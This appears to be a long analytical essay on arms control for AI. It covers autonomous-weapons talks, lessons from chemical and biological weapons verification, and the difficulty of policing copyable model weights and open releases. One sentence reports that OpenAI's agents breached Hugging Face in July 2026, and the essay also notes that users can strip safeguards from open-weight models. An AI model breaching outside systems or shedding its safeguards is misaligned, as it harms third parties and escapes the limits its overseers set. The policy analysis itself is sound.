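The EU's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes. The nearest equivalent for military AI is a negotiation over autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without further approval, so the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*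 (News, 2026) notes that not all of these weapons use AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous because a human operator chooses the target.

The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft of 18 December 2025 from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, shows what an agreement might forbid. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that inherently cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also prohibit using any autonomous weapon against civilians. Most of these uses are already unlawful with any weapon.

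Under another clause, which went further, states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep "the minimum quantity necessary" for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. The negotiators' wording closely resembles the CWC's rule, because it names a kind of weapon and the permitted purposes, and limits the quantity to what those purposes require.

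That clause was probably deleted. On 3 September 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, announced that he had removed a paragraph which, according to Austria's delegate, "contained manufacturing and other issues". An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records his explanation that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. He thought the matter might return in future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The remaining text is closer to the Geneva Protocol's ban on use.

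The group also considered proposals to define these weapons by their intended purpose or primary function, but did not adopt them. Before the experts adopted their report, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" rather than on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A purpose test would be weak here because a manufacturer could describe a drone as remotely piloted and call its autonomous mode a backup for lost radio contact.

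A definition based on capability determines which weapons the rules cover, and further tests determine which of those weapons or uses are unlawful. The CWC uses toxicity and purpose in much the same way. Autonomous weapons are an easier case than general AI in one respect. The December draft describes a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, so object-recognition software in a farmer's drone is not covered until someone joins it to a weapon. The weapon is good evidence of a military purpose, but it does not show whether a human approves each strike. According to A News, public information does not always settle how far people were involved in a particular attack.

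The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, but governments disagreed on what should follow. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records a preparatory meeting the next week, at which Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, while Austria wanted the text to become the basis for negotiating a protocol. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, then proposed that the Review Conference in November launch negotiations.

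The conference ended early on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a stronger text. Under the new two-year mandate, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, which could make it a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

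Campaigners want to draw the line instead at weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition, called in August for negotiators to address a ban on anti-personnel systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, along with unpredictable ones. A ban on targeting people would again depend on purpose, but only in the narrow sense of what a weapon is meant to attack.

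### The same program for medicines and poisons

A small experiment from 2022 shows why an AI system's purpose is harder to determine when the system isn't part of a weapon. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and colleagues described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. A drug discovery company normally set its AI software to avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on the misuse of science, the researchers set it to look for them instead. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical warfare agents.

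The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) calls the results possible biochemical weapons and refers to "blueprints". This wording is too strong because the researchers made none of the molecules, the predictions could be wrong, and turning a listed molecule into a usable weapon would take much more work. The article adds that existing controls on chemical weapons would limit or prevent some of this. The CWC would prohibit making any of the 40,000 molecules as a weapon, even if no schedule named it.

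The software was a tool for finding medicines before the experiment, and it could go back to that work afterwards. The company, the staff and most of the program stayed the same, so an inspector who came the following week might have found nothing unusual. The researchers made their list to warn people, so a rule based on purpose would have to permit it and forbid an identical list held by a poisoner.

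Even this specialised program had an ambiguous purpose. The purpose of a tool for making fake nudes is clear from its design, but that of a tool for predicting toxicity is not, because a chemist needs the same prediction to avoid a poison as to find one. A general model has the same ambiguity in almost every subject.

### Is a fermenter any different?

One could reply that a fermenter, the steel tank in which a factory grows microbes, is also general-purpose. It can produce vaccine, animal feed or anthrax, and you can't tell from the tank which one its owner intends to make. The same is true of many reaction vessels in chemical plants. If the CWC can cope with a factory that could make either pesticide or nerve agent, then AI's generality is not a new problem.

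The counter-reply is right about the equipment, but using a factory leaves evidence. Iraq told United Nations inspectors that its Al Hakam plant made protein for animal feed. Suppliers' records showed, however, that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that, and much of it had come in large drums better suited to a factory than a clinic. Faced with such evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and the inspectors had Al Hakam demolished the following year.

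Even with physical evidence to examine and unusually strong powers after a lost war, the inspectors took about four years to break the feed story. But anyone telling that lie had to account for tonnes of material. Feed would have needed customers, and missing growth medium must have gone somewhere. Production also tends to leave residues in pipes, filters and waste, which a laboratory can analyse. A tank cannot grow anthrax and produce feed at the same time, and switching between them takes cleaning and fresh supplies.

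Two objects that look the same may still differ in something an instrument can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the outwardly identical SS-25. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons that their different warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. Research into models' inner workings has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

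Better instruments may not do much to reveal what a model is being used for. A perfect reading of the weights would show what the model can do and perhaps how it tends to behave, but a lawful user and a criminal can have the same weights. Both need electricity and chips to run the model, and neither uses up an ingredient that would reveal their purpose. The model can switch from one purpose to the other between two requests, or serve both at once, without any cleaning or new supplies.

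Evidence of a model's purpose does exist in its fine-tuning data, its standing instructions, the way a company advertises it, and logs of what users asked and received. An AI company that keeps good logs may know more about its customers' purposes than a chlorine supplier does. But the operator controls those logs and can delete them or never create them. Iraq's records were unreliable too, but inspectors could compare them with foreign invoices and with the plant itself. If a defence ministry ran a general model on its own machines and showed inspectors a log full of translation and logistics requests, the inspectors would have much less to compare it with.

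## Does AI's place in the economy rule out a ban?

A defence ministry that was obeying the ban might still refuse to open its logs, because they would show foreign inspectors what its analysts were working on. An AI company would have similar worries about its trade secrets. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector can learn that has nothing to do with the ban. We can test how much this matters by comparing the chemical and biological weapons treaties, since both affect large civilian industries but only the chemical treaty has inspectors.

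### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

States spend heavily on weapons that they could agree not to build. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they don't agree, because a state can prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

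They set this out in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches. In each period, a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the two states save by avoiding conflict and wasted effort, and it is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for honesty. G is how much better off the cheat is if it becomes armed than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 because future benefits count for a little less than present ones. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the expected profit from cheating.

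Suppose that δ is close enough to 1 to ignore, λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10. The expected profit from cheating, before any penalty, is then 0.1 × 50 − 1, or 4. The expected penalty is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 4 only if τ, the chance of detecting a failed attempt, is at least one third. If spies and satellites would detect only one failed attempt in five, they could not sustain this deal.

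Inspections raise τ, but they can also improve the inspecting state's prospects in a war. If its prospects improve enough, that state does better by breaking the deal and attacking. A workable agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable to attack, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that, by their estimate, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that after the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament.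 The most successful agreement of those years limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

### Distinguishability and integration

How severe this trade-off is depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states manage to limit some weapons and not others. They propose an explanation based on two properties that vary across technologies.

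Distinguishability is how easy it is to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high when the military version looks different, is developed separately, appears in different places, and takes a long time to make from the civilian version. When distinguishability is low, states need more intelligence gathering or more intrusive inspections to catch a violation.

A technology is highly integrated when it has many military or civilian uses and adding more costs little. High integration makes each inspection more damaging. An inspector in a drone factory, for example, might learn about the motors and power systems used in many products that no treaty covers.

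Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with since the industrial revolution. They split some technologies by period, which produced 29 cases, and rated each property as high or low.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections |
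| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreement possible, often with intrusive inspections | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, recent drones and biotechnology since 1953. A "dead zone" for arms control |

By their own scoring, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

A technology can become easier to control over time, as rockets did. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known launch centres. American negotiators dropped the demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles.

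Satellites became harder to bring under arms control. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. By the 1980s, both armed forces and shipping companies relied on satellites. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems.

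Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will probably look like civilian AI, so an inspector would need access to its inner workings. Governments would refuse, because even limited access might reveal something about their other weapons or their companies' products. They suggest regulating behaviour instead, although other states could then respond only after the damage. CISAC's *Dual Use Deception* (2024), the announcement of a talk by the same scholars at Stanford University, explicitly places foundation models in the dead zone. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

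But AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out components, means of production and technologies that merely improve weapons, such as electricity. In an online appendix, they grade some of these anyway, and rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated. No state has seriously tried to restrict either by treaty. They excluded these technologies mainly because their study is about efforts to manage weapons. They add that states had little to gain from mutual restraint in these technologies, so counting them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. The verdict on AI therefore extends the theory to a kind of technology that the study deliberately excluded. The data include hardly any general-purpose technologies that governments feared enough to want to limit.

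The dead zone also has only five cases. For one of them, motor vehicles, the summary of results lists no attempted agreement. In another, biotechnology, states did agree to a ban, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Vaynman and Volpe count the BWC as moderate support for their argument because it has no means of verification. That is reasonable for judging whether states can verify a ban, but less so for judging whether they can agree on one.

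### How the chemical industry came to accept inspectors

The chemical industry became subject to international inspection despite its size. It supplies nearly every other industry, and Vaynman and Volpe put the value of its products at $3–4 trillion a year. When the Soviet Union accepted mandatory on-site inspections in 1987, negotiators turned to the thousands of civilian plants that could make chemical weapons. Inspections risked exposing secrets about armed forces' conventional weapons and companies' processes and recipes.

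American companies helped write the rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). According to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, an advocacy paper from the American debate over ratification, industry representatives helped draft its procedures for reporting and inspection, and companies tested them independently. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the treaty's regulations for American firms, credits US industry with a key role in the annex on confidentiality. The treaty forbids members to use it as a pretext for holding back trade and development.

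Under a procedure called managed access, inspectors can enter a site, but the host may lock data in a safe or cover sensitive equipment. A plant manager could hide the control panel of a new reactor, for example, and still let inspectors examine the tanks and pipes that would show whether the plant was making a nerve agent. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements, and a routine visit to a plant that makes Schedule 3 chemicals normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

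The chemical industry had reasons to cooperate with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Regulators already inspected its plants for safety and pollution, so it was used to official visits, and much of its technology was old enough that competitors had little to learn from it. The industry also depended on exports, which *Business backs the CWC*, a collection of business statements, puts at $60 billion for American companies. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so American producers stood to lose sales if the Senate refused to ratify it.

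Some American businesses still objected to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The opening speaker at a Senate hearing in April 1997 warned of new regulations, unconstitutional searches and industrial espionage by foreign competitors. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists American companies' four main concerns as trade secrets, legal liability, effects on trade and the cost of compliance. But *Industry strongly supports CWC* estimates that about 140 companies were the most likely to face routine inspections and more detailed reporting. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small firms, denied opposing the treaty and said it did not expect its members to be affected. The Senate approved ratification five days before the treaty took effect.

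Industry support did not guarantee that the US government would keep its promises. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the treaty's first two years, reports that inspectors had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants by mid-June 1999, but that the United States had not yet declared its chemical industry. Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and it added exemptions that weakened the treaty. One lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and another bars chemical samples from leaving the country. During one early visit, American officials refused to lend the inspectors a plug adapter or let them buy one nearby. Several governments threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the United States declared its plants.

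### Why the biological protocol failed

The BWC's negotiators left out inspections because the Soviet Union would have found them unacceptable. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and saw little military value in them, so it assumed the Soviets had little reason to cheat. In 1995, members started negotiating a protocol to repair this omission. By spring 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a compromise text that would require states to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some production plants, and to accept a limited number of visits. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected it and said further drafting could not fix it. Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002, when members settled for annual meetings instead.

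American drug companies had opposed routine visits because inspectors could learn their trade secrets. Genetic engineering had made biotechnology firms dependent on recent discoveries, and a firm's most valuable possession might be a strain of bacteria or the method for growing it. An inspector could carry away a strain on a swab. Inspectors could learn much less of value from a mature chemical plant, because the main asset was often the plant itself.

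Biodefence gave governments their own secrets to protect. Scientists who test vaccines and detectors against dangerous microbes learn which microbes defeat them, which is information an enemy would want. Some defensive work was also hard to tell from offensive work. In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agent, to understand the threat. American officials considered the project lawful, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

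Negotiators also argued over export controls, which had little to do with inspection. Since 1985, the Australia Group, a group of mostly Western countries, has coordinated restrictions on exporting equipment and materials that could help to make chemical or biological weapons. Iran and several other developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen such restrictions for members in good standing, and the United States feared that it would.

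The United States complained that visits would put commercial and military secrets at risk, and also that they would be too weak to catch a determined cheat. Stricter visits would catch more cheating but expose more secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Britain and Germany, which had large drug industries and biodefence programmes of their own, were still willing to accept much the same text. They faced the same technology, so the technology cannot by itself explain the American decision.

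### Two similar technologies with different results

Vaynman and Volpe give chemistry and modern biology the same grades. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little integrated into the armed forces as weapons but highly integrated into the civilian economy. To explain why the chemical ban included inspectors, they look at which concern mattered more in the negotiations. Military officials saw benefits in chemical inspections and few risks, and governments persuaded an industry with ageing secrets to go along. In biology, a young industry with much to hide strongly resisted inspections. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it.

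This account of the two negotiations is plausible, but it relies on an industry's age and regulation, which the high and low grades do not capture. It is also easier to give once the outcomes are known. Physical evidence mattered too, because quantities are much weaker evidence of purpose in biology than in chemistry. Daley similarly attributes the protocol's failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, and thinks the nature of the technology made those disputes harder to settle. Vaynman has since written about political causes as well. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a summary of her new book, a change of leader or social unrest can create uncertainty that makes an arms control agreement possible.

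The comparison suggests that AI's importance to the economy matters less than what inspectors would see and who would object. On both counts, AI looks more like biotechnology than like the chemical industry. An AI developer's most valuable secrets are recent and include training methods that a competitor could quickly use. The industry also lacks the long experience of government inspection that made chemical companies relatively relaxed about foreign inspectors. Military secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than for either technology. Chemical weapons belonged to a few specialised units, so armed forces could reveal them without revealing much else, but they are likely to use AI across logistics, intelligence, planning and target recognition.

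### Foundation models and the machines that train them

*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies the same two properties to foundation models. GPT here stands for general-purpose technology. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, argues that states will want these models throughout their economies to raise productivity, and that the same models will strengthen their armed forces. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort casualties on a battlefield, and one that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence reports.

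He cites an estimate that applications built on foundation models could help with around half of the tasks in the economy. The estimate does not show how much businesses already use the technology or how badly they would miss it, but it suggests why governments might be reluctant to restrict the technology broadly.

Hickey looks separately at the inputs to a model, its abilities, the system built around it and the way people deploy it. Civilian and military uses are hard to separate at every stage, although he considers computing power the most promising of the inputs. The more general a model's abilities, the less they reveal about its owner's intentions. Integration into the economy matters mostly once people deploy a model. The stage at which a ban applies is therefore important, because an unreleased model is not yet part of any hospital or supply chain.

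Daley places the large computing clusters used for training between missiles and biology. Like a missile silo, a cluster is a big fixed installation, and it needs power, cooling and specialised chips. Like a biotechnology plant, it could serve commercial, scientific and military purposes. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how a company organises its most valuable work or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers.

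His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. He thinks even this modest arrangement could create a cycle of distrust. If each side received only summary reports of chip use, these might still reveal over time when a laboratory runs its experiments or which machines often break down. The laboratory's government would then want to release less, leaving its rival less sure that it was complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country could cite that doubt and demand more access, which would increase the original fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle by extracting more information from the same reports.

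The chemical treaty addressed this problem through managed access. Daley proposes a digital counterpart, filterability, which would separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites early research that reduced the leakage of other information in six narrow tasks, but regards the approach as unproven against a major power's intelligence service. Unlike a sheet over a reactor, digital filtering would have to withstand years of statistical analysis.

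### Banning only the frontier

A ban could avoid much of the economic objection by covering only models more powerful than any now on sale. Companies could keep running and selling existing models, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention left the chlorine trade in place. No firm can yet depend on a model that nobody has built, so the immediate disruption would be far smaller than if governments shut down current products.

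Such a ban could also ease the problem of distinguishability that Vaynman and Volpe describe, the difficulty of telling military from civilian activity. A rule against all training runs above a certain size would apply to both, so inspectors would not need to know what a run was for. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests, which has never entered into force, takes this approach by banning every nuclear explosion, even one meant to dig a canal.

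The losses would still be real, but mostly in the future. Patients might wait longer for treatments that a stronger model could have helped find, and investors would lose returns on data centres built for larger training runs. Nobody can reliably estimate the benefits of systems that do not exist. Some useful research could continue under a size limit. AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took far less computation to train than the largest language models.

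The economic cost of a ban would also grow. According to Hickey, the computation used to train leading models doubled about every ten months between 2015 and 2022. At that pace, developers would take less than three years to reach a limit set at ten times the largest existing training run. From then on, the ban would hold back products that would otherwise have become ordinary. Governments could keep raising the limit, but it would eventually permit the systems it was meant to prevent.

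Daley doubts that any fixed amount of training computation can mark the frontier for long. More efficient algorithms could let a developer build a prohibited kind of model with a permitted amount of computation, and a model can gain abilities without a new training run by reasoning for longer before it answers. He still thinks monitoring large training runs makes sense in the near term, because they are visible and leave evidence before the model is finished. Horowitz and Kahn made the same point about algorithms in arguing against nuclear-style controls.

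Leaving existing products alone would do less to ease the fear of inspection. The clusters that run those products could also train new models, so inspectors would have to check them even if every product on them was legal. A company that lost no sales under the ban might still have to admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable buildings.

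## What changes when the banned thing can be copied?

An inspector inside an AI company's data centre can count the chips, but the model's weights are a file, and an employee could have sent a copy abroad the night before. Klyman and Piliero point out that other governments would more easily notice reactors, fuel or centrifuges crossing a border. Horowitz and Kahn's essay for AI Frontiers adds that models also spread because companies earn money by making them widely available.

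Chemical weapons offer a way to test how much this matters, because states have declared, guarded and destroyed whole stockpiles under inspection.

### Accounting for 72,000 tonnes

Between 1997 and July 2023, inspectors verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, enough to fill about 3,600 lorries at 20 tonnes each (OPCW, 2023). The last item was an American rocket containing sarin, which a plant in Kentucky destroyed on 7 July 2023. Destroying the American weapons alone took more than 30 years (VOA).

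A state joining the CWC first had to declare where it kept its weapons, which chemicals they contained and how much of each it held. Inspectors visited the stores, compared the contents with the declaration and could seal bunkers so that nobody could remove anything unnoticed. While a destruction plant was running, inspectors stayed on site to watch munitions go in, check samples and instrument readings, and compare the running total with the declaration. The treaty requires states to convert the chemicals, essentially irreversibly, into something unsuitable for weapons, and it bans dumping at sea, burial and open-pit burning. Most plants burned the chemicals or broke them down with water and other reagents. The OPCW planned to go on monitoring the closure of two American plants and the disposal of their waste after the last rocket was destroyed.

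As with Iraq's growth medium, a missing tonne of mustard gas must have gone somewhere, and the state has to explain where.

The method covers only what states declare. The news outlet This is Beirut, reporting on the milestone, noted that some states are believed to keep secret reserves, and Syria's declaration turned out to be seriously incomplete. Verified destruction therefore never proved that the world had no chemical weapons left. But a hidden stockpile is limited in size. A government that conceals ten tonnes needs a factory to make more, and what it has may leak, corrode its containers or lose strength with age.

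### The same steps for a file

Making a large AI model is like making a nerve agent in that both require an industrial facility, but the similarity mostly ends once the model is trained, because it can then be copied.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. The file is about 2.8 terabytes if each parameter takes one byte, and 5.6 if each takes two. Developers often use the smaller format. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used it to test GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that its staff reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests, so the compression seems to have had little effect on performance. A portable drive that holds a few terabytes fits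 in a pocket. Sending 2.8 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over six hours.

An inspector learns much less from counting copies of a model's weights than from counting shells. A thousand shells can do more damage than one, and making them takes a factory, but anyone with a single copy of the weights can make any number of others. Inspectors could recognise a particular file by its hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the contents, and a match would mean the file is almost certainly there. But if the owner changes one parameter or encrypts the file, the hash will be completely different while the model remains just as useful. An encrypted copy also looks much like any other encrypted backup.

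Destroying the file is easier than proving that no copies remain. A technician can wipe or shred a drive far more quickly and safely than a plant can burn sarin. The owner can show that the drive is blank, but inspecting it can't rule out a copy on another drive. Copying leaves the original unchanged, so it doesn't create a shortfall that the owner would have to explain, as removing a tonne of sarin from a stockpile would.

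Access records could partly make up for the lack of a physical stockpile to measure. If a developer trained a model on machines that recorded every attempt to read or export the weights, and inspectors could trust those records, they would have some grounds for believing that no copy had left the machines. The recording would have to be in place before training began, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the history of a model that has already spent a year on ordinary servers.

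### After an open release

CAISI, an American government laboratory, tested GLM-5.2, the best model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without needing the company's cooperation. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on rented servers instead of using Z.ai's own service, so Z.ai had no technical means of watching or stopping the tests. Anyone with enough money to rent the chips could have run the model this way.

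A company that keeps its weights private can monitor requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model altogether. Open release permanently gives up these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK's AI Security Institute. Users can remove the safeguards, share the altered copy and run it on private machines. If Z.ai deleted its files and Hugging Face took down the page, existing downloads would still work. Removing a model from popular websites would deter casual users, but a determined user would only need to find one surviving copy.

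Many people also have good reasons to keep their copies. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to an outside company, and AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can later alter or withdraw the model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Either way, the owners of open-weight models would give them up less willingly than the United States gave up a stockpile it already considered obsolete.

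### Abilities that spread without the weights

Keeping a model's weights secret does not stop others from reproducing what it can do. In a method called distillation, developers send a strong model many questions and train another model to give similar answers. They never see the strong model's weights. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model to train a much smaller one, Alpaca, for less than $600. Models trained this way often pick up the style of the answers more easily than the knowledge behind them, so the method works best for a developer who already has a good model.

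Another way is to make the same discovery independently. AI researchers publish methods, change employers and try similar ideas on similar chips. Chemists also made parallel discoveries. In the early 1950s, chemists in Britain, Germany and Sweden separately investigated the family of compounds to which the nerve agent VX belongs, and some of them were looking for insecticides. A ban can cover independent discoveries if it prohibits everyone from making a given kind of thing, as the CWC does. A rule that only protected one company's weights from theft would not cover them.

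The delay before open-weight models match closed ones gives some idea of how fast abilities spread by these routes, since the companies have not released the closed models' weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, measured this delay with an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. A stricter version required the open-weight model to score higher than the leading model.

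AISI measured only hacking ability. It tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the long attack it matched only one that was nearly seven months old. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

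| Estimate | What it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking only | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 2 months when the best model's weights came out, 3 months by 3 December |

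These figures probably make open-weight models look somewhat closer to closed models than they are. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that private tests or hidden answers made up 60% of it, the gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. In the CAISI results, GLM-5.2 trailed a leading closed model, Mythos Preview, by 14 percentage points on a public software test and by 38 on a private one, although the tasks differed.

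Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, so no public comparison can include them. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance. If the factor of two is right, the four to six months that Epoch AI found in May would become eight to twelve.

Even if open-weight models take a year to match closed ones, that is little time for diplomacy. CWC members took 20 months after the Salisbury poisoning to agree on adding Novichok agents to a schedule, even though they already had a treaty, an inspectorate and a general ban. Governments that waited to negotiate until a closed model showed a dangerous ability would probably find the same ability in open-weight models before they had finished. But open-weight models will catch up only if developers keep training and releasing them, and an effective ban could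 stop that.

### Smallpox

Pathogens also copy themselves, and smallpox is the most useful case because governments have tried for decades to restrict who holds it.

In 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that vaccination had eradicated smallpox. About 75 laboratories had reported holding the virus in the mid-1970s, and the WHO asked them to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two acknowledged collections remained, one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to a Siberian laboratory in 1994. The Biological Weapons Convention permits both collections because their stated purpose is to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. WHO members planned to have them destroyed by the end of 1993 but have repeatedly postponed the decision.

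WHO inspectors visit the two laboratories to check their safety. They can't confirm that no smallpox exists elsewhere, so the WHO had to rely largely on what governments told it. In July 2014 a scientist clearing out a cold-storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. The United States had wrongly believed for some thirty years that it kept smallpox only in Atlanta.

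Soviet dishonesty did much more damage than American carelessness. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later wrote that the programme had produced smallpox by the tonne. At the time, a Soviet institute was one of the two official keepers of the virus.

The information needed to recreate smallpox is public too, because scientists published complete genomes of the virus in the 1990s. Each has about 186,000 letters and takes up less than 200 kilobytes as plain text. The weights of Kimi K3 are some 15 million times larger. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered for about $100,000. Destroying the collections in Atlanta and Siberia would therefore not remove smallpox for good. People who favour destruction conclude that scientists no longer need the samples, while their opponents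 conclude that destroying them would bring little security.

Something can be banned even if part of it can be reduced to a file. The smallpox virus's genome sequence has been available as a file for more than thirty years. The restrictions apply to making and holding the virus, and the WHO also tells laboratories not authorized to keep it to hold no more than a fifth of its genome as DNA, but neither rule covers the published sequence. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) note in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* that states' export controls on biology already cover software and technical knowledge as well as equipment.

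The BWC gave members nine months to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes, but no international body checked that they did. Checking would have had limited value, since a government could have burned every bomb in front of witnesses and kept one vial to grow more. A ban on AI model weights would have much the same problem, because a developer could delete the weights and keep a hidden copy.

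The comparison also makes AI look easier to control than it is. A file containing the smallpox genome is harmless until a skilled team with a specialised laboratory turns it into a virus, and many DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. By contrast, a competent engineer with a copy of an AI model's weights can have the model running on rented chips within a day or so.

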